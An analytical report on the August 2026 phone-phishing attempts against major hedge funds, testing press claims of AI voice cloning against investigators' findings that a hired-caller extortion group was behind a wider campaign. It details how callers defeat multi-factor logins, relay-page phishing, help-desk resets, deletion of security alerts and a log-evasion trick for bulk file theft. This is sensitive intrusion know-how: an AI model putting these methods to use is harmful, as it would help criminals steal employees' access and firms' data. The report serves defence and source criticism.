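# The August 2026 phone attacks on Wall Street hedge funds and the evidence for AI voice cloning

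## Voice phishing, voice cloning and company logins

Voice phishing, or vishing, is fraud by phone call or voice message in which the caller poses as someone trusted to obtain information or access. In early August 2026, callers tried it on employees of four large American hedge funds, Point72, Citadel, Millennium and Two Sigma, and of several private equity firms. *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* (Cohen, 2026) reported that the attackers used AI voice cloning. Google's investigators tie a wider campaign against the same industry to an extortion group, and *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) found that this group typically hires people to make its calls. Both accounts could be true if they describe different calls. Assessing them requires some knowledge of how the funds' staff log in and what voice software can do.

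### What a hedge fund keeps on its systems

A hedge fund pools investors' money and tries to make a profit in all kinds of markets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* lists the usual tools as borrowing to enlarge an investment and short-selling, or selling a security the fund does not own. The investors are typically pension funds, insurance companies and wealthy people, and the law requires less disclosure from a hedge fund than from a mutual fund. Hedge funds worldwide held a record $5.64 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026). Private equity firms, the other kind of company the callers targeted, buy whole businesses and sell them later, so their files contain many unpublished facts about those businesses.

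Much of a hedge fund's information is valuable only while it stays secret. A rival that knew the fund's positions (what it owns and what it has bet against) could trade against it. The fund's trading models, the programs that turn data into decisions to buy and sell, can be worth much more. Jane Street, a trading firm, sued Millennium in 2024 over the alleged theft of an options strategy for the Indian market, which Claims Journal (2024) described as worth a billion dollars. The two firms settled that December on undisclosed terms. An employee at Two Sigma made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, according to the SEC (2025). Neither case involved an outside intruder, so they suggest what a model is worth to its owner but don't show what a thief could get for it.

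Waratah Capital Advisors, a Toronto manager with C$4 billion, told its investors that an intruder had reached its data through an outside IT provider. The intruder got into backup systems that held key investor information, according to Hedgeweek's *Canadian hedge fund Waratah Capital reveals data breach*.

In data-theft extortion, criminals copy files and demand money not to publish them, without locking the victim's systems. They don't have to understand a trading model or find a buyer for one. Clients' personal details probably serve them at least as well as a secret algorithm, because clients and regulators react at once to a leak of them. The group that Larsen and colleagues followed searched victims' accounts for "confidential" and "SSN" (Social Security number), which fits this reading.

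*Don't Take the Bait*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that a mid-sized fund managing several billion dollars may have fewer than ten technology staff and rely on outside companies for monitoring. The fund's operations people also work to narrow trading windows and are used to acting fast on instructions from above. The four funds named in August are among the biggest in the business, so the point about small teams applies less well to them, but the point about haste may apply just as much.

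### An ordinary login, and how a phone call defeats it

On a normal morning, an analyst at one of these funds might open her laptop and go to the company's login page. The page belongs to a single sign-on service, which lets her use one company login for many applications, such as email, file storage and customer records. Okta and Microsoft both sell such services. After checking her username and password, the service asks for a second proof, because the fund uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs something besides the password. Depending on the set-up, she taps "approve" on a phone notification or types in a code from a text message or an authenticator app. The service then gives her browser a session token, a long string of characters that stands in for the completed login. For some hours afterwards, her browser presents the token to each application she opens, so she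 does not have to type the password again.

The applications check the token but not who is using it, so anyone with a working copy can generally read whatever the analyst can. The second proof has a similar limit, because a code works for anyone who enters it before it expires.

One way a phone call can break this sequence is by getting the analyst to hand over the second proof. The caller claims to be from the help desk, the staff who solve employees' computer problems, including lost passwords and login devices. Caller ID spoofing, which makes a call display a number that is not the caller's own, can make the claim more believable. In the simplest version, the caller asks for the code and she reads it out. *Scattered Spider* (2023), a warning from the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied governments about a criminal group of that name, lists this trick among the group's methods.

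The more elaborate version uses a relay page, a fake login page that immediately passes what the victim types to the real site and captures the resulting access, a technique known as "adversary-in-the-middle". The analyst enters her password on the fake page, and the attackers submit it to the real site, which sends the usual prompt to her phone. She approves it because the caller has just told her to expect it. The login may look normal to her. GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* describes pages of this kind that intercept the session token itself. A relay page fails against phishing-resistant MFA, which requires a second proof, such as a passkey or hardware key, that works cryptographically only with the genuine website. This kind of proof involves no code to read out and gives a fake site nothing the attackers can use.

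The other place is the help desk, which can reset the second proof for an impostor. The caller poses as the analyst and claims to be locked out and to have a new phone. If the help desk believes the caller, it changes her password and moves her second proof to a device the caller holds. She takes no part in this and may notice only when her own login stops working. The FBI and CISA describe criminals preparing carefully, often over several calls. Before asking for the reset, they find out what steps the help desk requires and collect the personal details they need from social media, leaked databases and further calls to staff. Good hardware keys do not by themselves prevent this, because the caller can claim that a key is lost and persuade the help desk to replace it.

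Criminals can also get past MFA while saying little or nothing to anyone at the company. In an MFA fatigue attack, they send approval requests repeatedly until a tired employee accepts one. In SIM swapping, they persuade a mobile carrier to move the employee's number to a SIM card the criminals control, so that codes sent by text arrive on the criminals' phone.

None of these methods needs a computer-made voice, and phone fraud is older than convincing voice clones. The Lapsus$ group was active in 2021 and 2022, before tools that clone a voice well from a few seconds of audio were on general sale. Ullrich's *Scattered Spider Related Domain Names* (2025) notes that Scattered Spider's techniques replicate those of Lapsus$ and that persuading people takes few technical tools. The FBI and CISA first warned about Scattered Spider in November 2023, and in July 2025 they updated the warning to say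 that the group also impersonates employees to the help desk. In the first half of 2025, callers posing as IT support got into companies' customer databases at Salesforce, a business software firm, and extortion demands followed under the name ShinyHunters. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) says of these attacks that voice phishing is "not, in itself, a novel or innovative technique". Google later disclosed that similar activity had reached one of its own Salesforce databases. Early in 2026, callers were telling employees that the company was updating its MFA settings, according to ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns*. By then Google was also tracking UNC6671, a group, or several closely linked groups, that SecurityWeek lists under the names BlackFile, Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon. TechNadu's *Pink Extortion Group Linked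 to UNC6671 and The Com* reports that incident responders link many of these gangs to The Com, a loose online collective. The gangs may share members or just copy one another. Larsen and colleagues judge UNC6671 and ShinyHunters to be separate operations.

### How software copies a voice

A voice clone is computer-generated speech that imitates a particular person's voice, made from recordings of that person. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of speech by many different people. The model learns how written words correspond to sounds and how speakers differ in pitch, timbre, accent and pace. This training is expensive, but the company selling the tool has already paid for it. The user supplies a short recording of the person to copy. The software extracts a numerical description of the voice from the recording, then uses it to generate speech in that voice from any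 text the user types, including words the person never said. Another version of the technique converts one person's live speech into another person's voice, keeping the same words and timing.

Ropes & Gray say that cloning a voice can take as little as three seconds of recorded speech, and that some commercial tools cost under fifty dollars a month. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives the same three-second figure in *AI电诈入侵华尔街，2000亿规模对冲基金遇袭* (2026). Ropes & Gray cite no test for that figure, and it is best taken as the minimum for getting any likeness at all. A recording that short can capture very little of how someone hesitates, jokes or gets impatient. Experimenters have tested the separate question of whether a likeness fools a colleague.

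The supply of recordings also limits whose voice is easy to copy. A fund's chief executive has probably spoken at conferences or on podcasts, but its help desk staff probably have not.

### Four kinds of caller

Vishing requires only a phone call and a convincing story, with no special software. The press uses the term more loosely. Claims Journal's *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026) explains it as criminals who "use technology to mimic voices", a definition under which every vishing call involves a fake voice. A firm that confirms a vishing attempt can then appear to have confirmed the use of a voice clone. The voice on a vishing call can be any of at least four different things.

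| Caller | Who chooses the words | Voice the victim hears | Can it answer an unexpected question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human caller | A person, live | The caller's own | Yes |
| Human with a voice changer | A person, live | The caller's, altered by software | Yes |
| Recorded clone | A person, in advance | A copy of a particular person's | No |
| AI caller | Software, live | Cloned or generic | Yes, within the software's ability |

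Voice changers, voice clones and AI callers can overlap. A voice changer may only disguise the caller's accent or sex, or it may make the caller sound like a particular person, in which case the victim hears a cloned voice but is talking to a human. An AI caller, meaning software that holds a phone conversation by itself, doesn't have to imitate anyone. 凤凰网 distinguishes recordings that a fraudster prepares and plays back from newer systems that listen and reply in a cloned voice with almost no delay. A recording suits a voicemail or a few urgent words at the start of a call, but it would work poorly for guiding an employee through a login page, because it can't respond to the employee's questions and typing mistakes.

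A cloned voice may make a call more persuasive, but it does not make the call much cheaper if a person still has to do the talking. Only an AI caller would let a gang ring thousands of employees at once without hiring more people. AI can also help before anyone dials. Ropes & Gray describe software that assembles a dossier on each target in minutes from organisation charts, filings and social media, and *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (Randall, 2026) mentions personalised scripts. A call could therefore be "AI-enabled" even if a person makes it in their own voice.

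How much a clone helps also depends on whom the caller impersonates. An employee who gets a call from "the help desk" usually doesn't expect a particular voice, so any confident stranger can play the part. A clone helps more when the listener knows the impersonated person, as when a caller poses as the chief financial officer to an operations clerk, or as a colleague to a small in-house help desk. Staff at an outside contractor that runs the help desk, one of Scattered Spider's usual targets, may never have heard the real employee speak. A report of callers posing as IT staff is therefore, if anything, mild evidence against cloning, though it does not rule it out.

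### Targeted, attempted, breached

Accounts of the August campaign also differ in what they count. A firm was *targeted* if the attackers prepared to attack it, for example by building a fake login page with its name in the address. They *attempted* an attack if they contacted its staff, and *breached* the firm if they entered its systems. Headline writers tend to use "targeted" or "hit" for all three.

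*Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* (Paganini, 2026) names Blackstone, Bridgewater, KKR and Moody's among the companies whose employees the attackers built fake sites for. A fake site is evidence that a company was targeted, but not that anyone there answered a call. Two Sigma described an "attempted vishing campaign" and said it had no indication of any effect on its data or systems, so by its own account it falls between being targeted with a fake site and being breached. *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), from Goodwin, another law firm, reports that dozens of prominent financial institutions were targeted and that at least one major asset manager confirmed a breach in a filing with a state regulator. A breach can range from a few minutes' access to a single mailbox to the loss of every shared file.

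Outside researchers can find a fake website without help from the company it imitates, but usually only the company learns of the calls, and only if employees report them. Breaches become public when the law requires a notice or when the extortionists publicize them. Dividing the number of known breaches by the number of fake sites therefore gives no reliable success rate, because some firms on the list may never have received a call, and some that lost data may have paid and kept quiet.

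## What the funds and the press said in August 2026

Bloomberg broke the story on Wednesday 5 August 2026, in an article by Hema Parmar, Katherine Burton and Sridhar Natarajan that Claims Journal reprinted. Reuters reported it the same day, and the Financial Times added one important detail. Almost everything the public knows about the calls to the four hedge funds comes from these three reports, which rely mostly on anonymous sources. Two Sigma was the only fund to make a statement on the record.

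### The first reports

Point72 told its investors on that Wednesday that hackers had attacked it, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. The firm was still reviewing the incident, but its first indications were that the hackers had not stolen any client information. The source may have been an investor, who could report the message accurately but would have had no independent way to check it. Point72 itself may not have known much yet, because working out what an intruder has read usually means going through login and download records, which can take weeks.

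Bloomberg's sources also said that attackers had tried to get into the systems of Millennium, Two Sigma, Citadel and several unnamed private equity firms. Millennium, Citadel and Point72 declined to comment, which is not evidence either way. The evidence is weakest for Millennium. Fortune ran the same text as Claims Journal, with a note that Bloomberg had added Millennium in an update, and Reuters did not name the firm. It is unclear how much Bloomberg's sources could have known about firms other than their own. Security staff at rival funds warn each other about attacks, so a person at one fund might have heard about calls to the others only second-hand.

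Two Sigma, which manages $75 billion, answered through a spokesperson whom Bloomberg did not name. The spokesperson said that the security team had "responded quickly" to an attempt aimed at "Two Sigma and other investment managers", that there was "no indication" of any impact, and that the firm was still monitoring the situation. This is the best evidence from any of the funds, because the spokesperson could draw on the findings of the people who had dealt with the calls, but the statement was carefully worded and the firm had every reason to reassure its clients. Bloomberg wrote that Two Sigma had "thwarted" the attempt, which is a little stronger than the statement it quoted. "No indication" means that the security team had looked and found nothing so far. The statement leaves open whether any employee gave a caller a password or a code.

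*Major Wall Street firms targeted in attempted cyberattacks, sources say*, by Biswas, Satter and Sen of Reuters, cites two people familiar with the matter, who described phone calls in which criminals tried to trick employees into granting access or handing over sensitive information. One of them described Point72's message to investors much as Bloomberg's source had. This may have been the same person, so the two reports may not independently confirm each other. Two Sigma had not yet answered Reuters's questions.

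Reuters also made the event sound more ordinary than Bloomberg did. Cybersecurity experts told Biswas and colleagues that hackers routinely try to break into major financial institutions. The reporters added that criminals still use phone calls widely because the calls work, and gave Scattered Spider as an example. They mentioned AI only in a closing paragraph about cyberattacks on companies around the world.

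The Financial Times gave the most specific account of a call, which 金融界's *华尔街大型对冲基金遭遇网络攻击，Point 72和城堡被盯上* (2026) relayed in Chinese on 6 August. One person told the newspaper that criminals had posed as support staff at one hedge fund, contacted employees and tried to get the login details for their authenticator apps. Thirty-five minutes later, 钛媒体's *华尔街大型对冲基金遭遇网络攻击，Point 72和城堡被盯上* carried almost the same text but replaced the newspaper's name with "according to reports", so its readers could not tell where the claim came from.

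Both Chinese sites used the term 客服人员, which normally means customer service staff. Gurov (2026), in *Thwarting the AI Vishing Attacks That Targeted Point72, Citadel, Two Sigma*, attributes the same detail to the Financial Times but calls the impersonated staff the firm's help desk. "Help desk" makes more sense, since a fund's employees would not expect customer service to call about their own logins.

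The source of this account is unnamed, and so is the fund. The source knew what role the callers had played and which app they were after, so the source was probably handling the incident or had spoken to people who were. The callers presumably wanted a code or an approval. The Chinese versions contain nothing about cloned voices or whether any employee complied.

### FINRA's contact with its members

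A separate person told Bloomberg that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) had been in touch with member firms about recent attempted breaches. FINRA oversees broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its spokesperson declined to comment. The source could have worked at FINRA or at any firm it had contacted, and either way would have known about the contact.

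The subject of FINRA's contact with its members is less clear. Hedge fund managers generally answer to the SEC and are not themselves FINRA members, though some have affiliated brokers that are. FINRA may have been passing on a warning to firms that had received no calls. Bloomberg wrote that the contact was about "recent attempted breaches", while Cohen wrote "the attempted breaches". Cohen's wording ties the contact more firmly to the hedge fund calls.

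In March 2026, FINRA opened the Financial Intelligence Fusion Center, a secure portal where it and its members share information about fraud threats and coordinate their responses. Bloomberg did not report whether FINRA used the portal in August.

### How "mimic voices" became cloned executives

The claim that the callers used cloned voices seems to go back to one sentence by Parmar and colleagues. Citing people familiar with the matter, they wrote that the attack featured vishing, "in which cyber criminals use technology to mimic voices". The sources may have told the reporters that these callers used such technology, or they may have said only "vishing" and the reporters added their own inaccurate explanation of the word.

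The clause about criminals seems slightly more likely to be a definition of vishing, because it says they "use" technology, in the present tense, while the attack "featured" vishing, in the past. But the attribution to the sources comes at the end of the sentence and formally covers all of it.

The lack of further detail also points towards a definition. A reporter who learned that callers had copied somebody's voice would surely ask whose, and would probably print at least that it was an executive's or a colleague's. Parmar and colleagues mentioned no such person and never used the word "clone". Biswas and colleagues, whose sources described the same calls, wrote nothing about how the voices sounded, and Two Sigma's spokesperson spoke of vishing without mentioning AI. This is only weak evidence against cloning, because an employee might not have noticed anything odd about a cloned voice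 and the sources might not have heard such details.

Bloomberg also quoted Vinod Paul, president of Align Managed Services, which helps hedge funds with IT and cybersecurity. Paul said that hackers "can also listen into a phone call" and imitate the speakers' voices, tone and phrasing, and that they can now attack 1,000 targets where they used to manage 50. He was describing what hackers can do in general, and Bloomberg did not report that he had worked on any of the August incidents, though he may well have heard about them privately through his clients in the industry. Will Wilson, chief executive of Antithesis, which finds faults in software, said that AI had made it possible "to execute attacks at scale". He was talking about lax software practices, whereas the August callers were trying to deceive people.

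Other writers soon combined these details and retold the story. Cohen's article for the trade site InvestmentNews, which linked to Bloomberg's, appeared at 1.12 p.m. New York time on 5 August. Less than two hours later, the Russian state news site Vesti published *Хакеры атаковали компании Уолл-стрит, используя клонирование голосов* (Мамров, 2026). On 6 August, a Swedish business site published *Attack mot Wall Streets största fonder* (Hannasdotter, 2026), and the news site American Bazaar published *Wall Street under cyber siege as major financial firms face attacks* (Sunil, 2026). The financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried *AI电诈入侵华尔街，2000亿规模对冲基金遇袭*, by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, whose software produced the entry *AI Voice-Cloning Attacks Target Major Wall Street Firms*. These accounts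 differ on whose voice the callers copied.

| Source | Whose voice or identity the callers used | Likely origin of the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal (Bloomberg's text) | Nobody in particular | – |
| Cohen | Nobody in particular, but with "AI voice cloning" | "Technology" read as AI |
| Мамров | A company executive | None in Bloomberg's text |
| Hannasdotter | A colleague | Perhaps the Financial Times's report, joined to the voice claim |
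| Sunil | "Legitimate executives or colleagues" | Partly Paul's general remark |
| Gurov | IT staff and colleagues | The Financial Times and Insurance Business, a trade site |
| 量子位 | People whose phone calls the hackers had overheard | Paul's general remark |
| OECD | Executives | News articles that the software processed |

Cohen's change was small but probably had the most influence, because it came within hours and gave others a simple phrase to repeat. It was an easy change to make, since Bloomberg's article later discusses AI at some length. In the body of his article, Cohen stayed closer to Bloomberg and defined vishing as the use of technology to "clone or mimic" voices.

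Мамров cited Bloomberg for the claim that the attackers cloned an executive's voice. Frank on Fraud's *AI Voice Clone Cyberattacks Hit Major Investment Firms* also cited Bloomberg and wrote that the attackers had copied the voices of "key executives". Bloomberg could have removed a mention of an executive between versions of its article, but there is a little evidence that it did not. 鲍, in *黑客瞄准华尔街顶级对冲基金发动新一轮网络攻击*, retold the Bloomberg article without listing Millennium, possibly from a version that predated the update. 鲍 wrote that the hackers used technical means to imitate human voices, but did not mention an executive. Мамров and Frank on Fraud may have been thinking of the best-known kind of voice-clone fraud, in which an employee hears the boss order an urgent payment. None of the unnamed sources in the original reports is known to have mentioned an executive.

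In Hannasdotter's version, which is more vivid than any of the original reports, criminals with AI-cloned voices called staff at Citadel, Point72 and Two Sigma, sounded like a colleague and asked for approval codes. The Financial Times's source had described calls to a single fund from people posing as support staff. Paul had said that hackers can listen in on calls and imitate the speakers, but 量子位 reported that the hackers who attacked Wall Street had done so.

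Companies that sell defences were among the most confident. Gurov, chief information security officer at HYPR, which sells identity checks, opens his post with attackers who used cloned voices to ring help desks and press them into resetting logins. The Financial Times's source had described calls in the opposite direction, from a false help desk to employees, as Gurov himself explains a few paragraphs later. HYPR's product checks the identity of a person who asks the help desk for a reset, so it would do less for an employee called by someone pretending to be the help desk. HYPR offered the product free to affected financial firms until 30 October.

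Ben Colman, who runs Reality Defender, a seller of deepfake detection software, wrote in *Wall Street's Phone Calls Prove a Voice is No Longer Proof* that the asset managers had learned not to trust a familiar voice, although none of them had reported hearing one. A commercial motive doesn't fully explain his claim, because Arsen, another vendor, suggested only that AI voice deepfakes "may be implicated" in its post *Hedge Funds Targeted by Vishing*. That is about as much as Bloomberg's sentence can support.

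The OECD entry made the claim look more official. The OECD's software classified the event as an AI incident because the article it had processed "explicitly mentions" voice cloning, and it called the AI system's role "pivotal". The OECD labels this text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the organisation's official view. On 19 August, JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) cited "recent reporting" on vishing and stated, without qualification, that scammers were using voice cloning to imitate trusted contacts. The bank may have had its own cases in mind, but it did not mention any in that passage.

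By late August, a reader could find about ten articles and posts that treated voice cloning as established. They add almost nothing to Bloomberg's sentence as evidence, because none identifies a new witness. Good evidence of cloning would be an analysed recording, or an employee who recognised a colleague's voice and then learned that the colleague had never called. No fund has published such evidence. The funds may hold some privately, so the press record can't rule cloning out, but it gives the claim very little support. In the one detailed account of a call, the callers posed as the help desk, which would not normally require a cloned voice.

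### Did the attackers come close?

There appears to be no source for the claim that the attackers came close to getting in, though their attempts prompted Point72 to write to its investors and FINRA to contact its members. The people who spoke to Bloomberg and Reuters described attempts without saying how far the attackers got, and Two Sigma's statement is evidence against the claim. None of the four funds has described a near miss, such as an employee typing a password into a fake page just before the security team cut off the session.

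Point72's case is the least clear. According to Bloomberg's sources, hackers had "attacked" Point72 but had "attempted to infiltrate" the other funds. Point72 also wrote to its investors, which a fund wouldn't normally do about a few strange phone calls. Something more serious may have happened there. But Point72 may have written because it knew the press was about to publish, and "attacked" is vague enough to cover a call that an employee ended after ten seconds.

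Its assurance also covered only client information, which does not include a fund's positions, its trading models or most of its internal email. An intruder could have read all of those and the message to investors would still have been true. Two Sigma's statement covered all of its data and systems.

Later reports mostly left out these distinctions. Cyber Daily's *Wall Street firms targeted in attempted AI-powered vishing attacks* (2026) reported that Point72 "could confirm" that no customer data had left the firm, although Bloomberg's source had described only first indications of this. Hedgeweek's *Major hedge funds fend off coordinated cyberattack campaign using AI-driven phishing tactics* credited the funds in general with defending themselves successfully. Мамров wrote that the attacked companies had reported stopping the hackers, but three of the four named funds had declined to comment.

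Other writers made the opposite mistake and suggested that the attacks had succeeded. Gurov wrote that "The attack worked anyway", without evidence that it had worked at any of the funds he named. ThreatCluster's *AI Voice Phishing Attacks Target Major Wall Street Hedge Funds* includes a software-generated summary in which callers trick employees into revealing sensitive information, followed by a line stating that nobody has reported a successful breach.

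Aviatrix, a network security company, made the strongest claims. It said UNC6671 had breached the hedge funds and private equity firms, stolen data on a large scale and then demanded ransoms. On 6 August, Cyber Daily had called the attacker unknown and said it had seen nobody claim responsibility. Google published its findings about UNC6671's campaign against financial and law firms the same day, and Aviatrix seems to have applied Google's general findings about the group's victims to the four funds.

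Google implied that some attacks in the wider campaign had succeeded. According to Paganini, it said that the attackers had probably used all the fake websites it listed in attempted intrusions, and that not all of these attempts had succeeded. As of 6 August, however, none of the companies named in the fake web addresses had confirmed a breach, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the law firm Greenberg Traurig had told Reuters that it had not suffered one. Successes elsewhere show that the method can work against firms of this kind, but they are poor evidence about what happened at Point72 or Citadel.

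SecureLogix's *Attackers targeted some of the biggest names in finance* repeats the positions of Point72 and Two Sigma and adds that Citadel declined to comment on whether anyone had breached its systems. The article came from the trade site Biometric Update, and SecureLogix dates it to 20 August. It states Point72's position more firmly than Bloomberg did, without mentioning first indications or a continuing review, but cites no new statement to justify the change. None of the four funds appears to have commented publicly again by early December 2026, and Point72 does not seem to have published the result of its review.

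## What Google's investigators saw the callers do

Google Threat Intelligence Group has published two reports on UNC6671 that describe the group's calls in far more detail than anyone has described the calls to the four hedge funds. The first, by Larsen and colleagues, came out on 15 May 2026, and the second, *UNC6671 Rebrands*, on 6 August, a day after Bloomberg's story. Google named no victims in either, so the reports are good evidence of how this group works but only indirect evidence of what happened at Point72 or Citadel.

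### An attack, step by step

The callers' preparation leaves almost nothing for a defender to find. *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (Diallo, 2026) describes Work Panel, a web console that at least one crew within this group has used to run its calls. Diallo works for the login company Okta, which got its material on the console from a source it does not identify. A caller types in a company's email domain, and a commercial contact database returns employees' names, job titles and direct phone numbers. The caller often also knows the name of the employee's manager before calling. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, relays researchers' findings that the group has phoned directors and vice presidents.

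The callers often ring the employee's own mobile phone, which bypasses any screening on the company's lines and her usual support channels. The only record of the call may then be an entry in her own phone, which the company will see only if she reports it. PYMNTS's *Hackers Spoof IT Helpdesk Numbers to Steal Enterprise Cloud Data* quotes Google as writing in August that the group spoofed the help desk's real number "in at least some recent cases". An employee who checked the number against the staff directory would find a match, but if she hung up and dialled it herself, she would reach the real help desk.

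The caller tells her that she urgently needs to switch to a passkey or update her MFA settings. This story explains the unfamiliar login page and any security alerts that arrive in the next few minutes. It is also believable because many companies are moving their staff to passkeys, partly to stop such attacks.

She then opens the relay page. A second criminal, the "manager" in Work Panel, watches her progress and decides what the page shows next. If the real service sends a prompt to her phone, the manager switches the fake page to a message about the prompt, so that the page matches what the caller is saying. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) explains that the method works even against number matching, a kind of MFA in which the employee must pick or enter the number that the login screen shows, because the caller tells her the number.

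The login service records all this as a successful login from an address that belongs to a hosting company or a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location. That address is a useful clue if the employee never uses such services. A list of known bad addresses helps less. Larsen and colleagues found that the group keeps changing its addresses and often starts using a fake site within minutes of registering it.

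A stolen session usually lasts only a few hours, so the attackers immediately register their own login device on the employee's account. They can then answer the service's prompts themselves. This step probably leaves the best trace of the attack, because the service logs the new device. Larsen and colleagues advise security teams to look for devices registered just after a failed or abandoned MFA attempt. An employee setting up a new phone can leave a similar record, so someone still has to check each match.

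The devices can also link one victim to another. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its own report on these gangs, *Dialing for Data* (2026), in November. It found that one crew had registered devices named "Pixel 10a" at several victims, according to IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026).

Login services commonly email the user when somebody adds a device or changes a password. The attackers already have access to the user's mailbox, so they delete these warnings. GuidePoint Security has repeatedly seen the same group do this, and Google found in August that they also delete security alerts addressed to the whole company. The attackers also use the mailbox to get into applications that have their own passwords instead of single sign-on. They request a password reset, follow the emailed link and delete the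 confirmation. Deleting an email doesn't erase the sender's record of it, so an investigator can often still confirm that a warning was sent.

The intruders first look around by hand, then run scripts that copy files from the company's cloud storage. In one case, a script downloaded more than a million files. In the early intrusions, Microsoft's logs recorded each copy as a download. The group later found a way to fetch files that is often logged as "accessed" instead, the same entry that appears when an employee opens a document. Many security teams watch for mass downloads and treat access as harmless. They can still detect the scripts by their speed, and in many cases by a mismatch in the log, where one field lists Microsoft Office as the application and another lists a scripting tool.

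The group emails a ransom note that lists what it has taken, offers up to three files as proof and gives the company 72 hours to make contact. Early victims had only 24 or 48 hours, and the longer deadline became standard in late January. Even 72 hours is rarely enough to work out what an intruder has copied, so executives have to decide whether to negotiate while relying partly on the criminals' account of the theft.

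The group sent its first notes from consumer email accounts with random names, which spam filters could catch. Since at least March, it has also used victims' own email and Microsoft Teams accounts, which makes the notes harder to miss and shows staff that the intruders have been inside. The group gave its name, BlackFile, only after the victim replied, or in a second email if the victim didn't. When companies stayed silent, it flooded employees with spam, left threatening voicemails for executives and, in severe cases, made false emergency calls to send armed police to someone's door, which is known as swatting. Its main threat was to publish the stolen data, but as of May, Google had seen it publish only samples and lists of files.

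Unit 42 found that these gangs sometimes return to the same organisation weeks after a failed attempt, according to IntelFusions.

### The hired callers

Larsen and colleagues wrote in one sentence of the May report that the calls are "typically made by 'callers' hired by the threat actor". This is the most important finding for the question of cloned voices, but they did not explain how they knew it, and "typically" allows for exceptions.

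Diallo's account of Work Panel supports them in much more detail. Operators who use the console have advertised on Telegram for fluent English speakers. Applicants may take a brief test, and the operators pay callers for each login they capture. The console doesn't show callers the passwords they help steal, so they can't sell them to a rival gang. An administrator can watch a caller's screen live without the caller knowing.

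Few of these precautions would make sense for an AI caller, since there would be no risk of it stealing from the people running it. The design is therefore fairly strong evidence that the console's author expected people to make the calls. GuidePoint Security found several installations of Work Panel among the servers behind the summer's fake sites, which confirms that the group was using the console then. But GuidePoint's description of the callers comes from Okta, so it is not independent evidence of the hiring.

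A human caller could still use a voice changer. Work Panel cannot place calls, so callers copy their account details from it into a separate phone program. Any voice software would run on the caller's computer and would not appear in Okta's material. The advertisements for fluent English speakers are weak evidence that operators rely on the callers' natural speech, because a gang that used voice changers would need fluent speakers too.

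Paying callers per capture also limits how much a gang could save with AI, because a failed call costs the operators a phone charge and some of a manager's time, but no wages. Replacing the callers with software would spare the gang from recruiting and supervising them, and it might allow more calls at once. Somebody, or some other software, would still have to steer the fake page during each call. Human callers paid this way are already cheap enough for what Larsen and colleagues call "high-volume" vishing.

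### Signs of AI

The clearest claim that anyone connected with the group used AI is about the console's code. Diallo thinks the developer of Work Panel probably "vibe-coded" it, meaning they built it largely by telling an AI tool what to write. The evidence is that the console has the ready-made cards and animated transitions that AI coding tools tend to produce. This evidence is fairly weak, because a human programmer who started from a popular template might produce something similar. If Diallo is right, AI helped one person build and maintain a product that many gangs can buy, and it lowered the cost of the attacks even if no caller used AI.

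Other parts of the operation are automated but don't need AI. Clicking a button registers a web address and copies a company's logo and colours onto a fake login page, and an ordinary script can copy a million files. The list of employees comes from a commercial database.

Larsen and colleagues noticed that the first ransom emails usually contain no errors but some of the follow-ups do, which suggested to them that people wrote the follow-ups. They may have suspected that software wrote the first emails, but a proofread template would also have no errors.

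Larsen and colleagues do not mention a synthetic voice in the May report, and neither do Diallo or GuidePoint Security. The passages of the August report that PYMNTS quotes describe the callers' story and the false phone number but not how the callers sounded. IntelFusions' summary of Unit 42's findings describes people posing as IT support and does not mention AI voices. CrowdStrike, another security company, titled its own August report *AI is Now Embedded Across Modern Adversary Operations*, but its highlights list the group, which CrowdStrike calls Cordial Spider, under attacks on trusted logins (CrowdStrike, 2026).

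Google's investigators almost certainly considered the possibility of voice cloning. In June, between the two reports, Google Cloud published a warning about cloned voices by McWalters (2026), *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*. It opens with an imagined case in which a fake executive calls the help desk, the reverse of UNC6671's method. A real case from Google's own investigations would have made a better opening, which suggests that the company had none it could discuss.

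These omissions count for less because investigators don't usually hear the calls. They mostly reconstruct the attacks from logs and ransom notes, and calls to personal phones are rarely recorded. An employee might not notice that software had altered a stranger's voice. The voicemails to executives can be replayed, though, and Larsen and colleagues report nothing unusual about how they sounded. People probably did the talking in most of UNC6671's calls, but it is much less certain whether some of them disguised their voices.

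### One group or several?

BlackFile announced in May that it was shutting down "under this name". In August, Google concluded that a common group of people was connected with BlackFile and four other brands, Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon. Google said it might also be plausible that former affiliates had split off or that separate gangs were sharing rented phishing tools, according to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions*. *Google стверджує, що хакери телефонують фінансистам заради зламу телефона і шантажу* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Google still considered one coordinated group the most likely explanation. Google suggested that the group might use several names to hide the total number of breaches and to keep trouble in one negotiation from affecting the others.

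The evidence for a single group is mostly technical. *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that fake pages for victims of different brands shared web domains and had matching code and design. In several cases, identical pages for different brands went live on the same day, according to *Blackstone, KKR and CME targeted in vishing wave tied to BlackFile crew* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

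Shared domains are stronger evidence of a single operator than the matching design is. Work Panel's author built it to sell to many operators, so any two customers would have similar pages, but each customer is supposed to register domains through its own account. GuidePoint Security found that one registrar account links the main set of fake sites to the group's email, its file storage and one of its consoles. That suggests one operator, or at least one person who runs the technical side for several crews.

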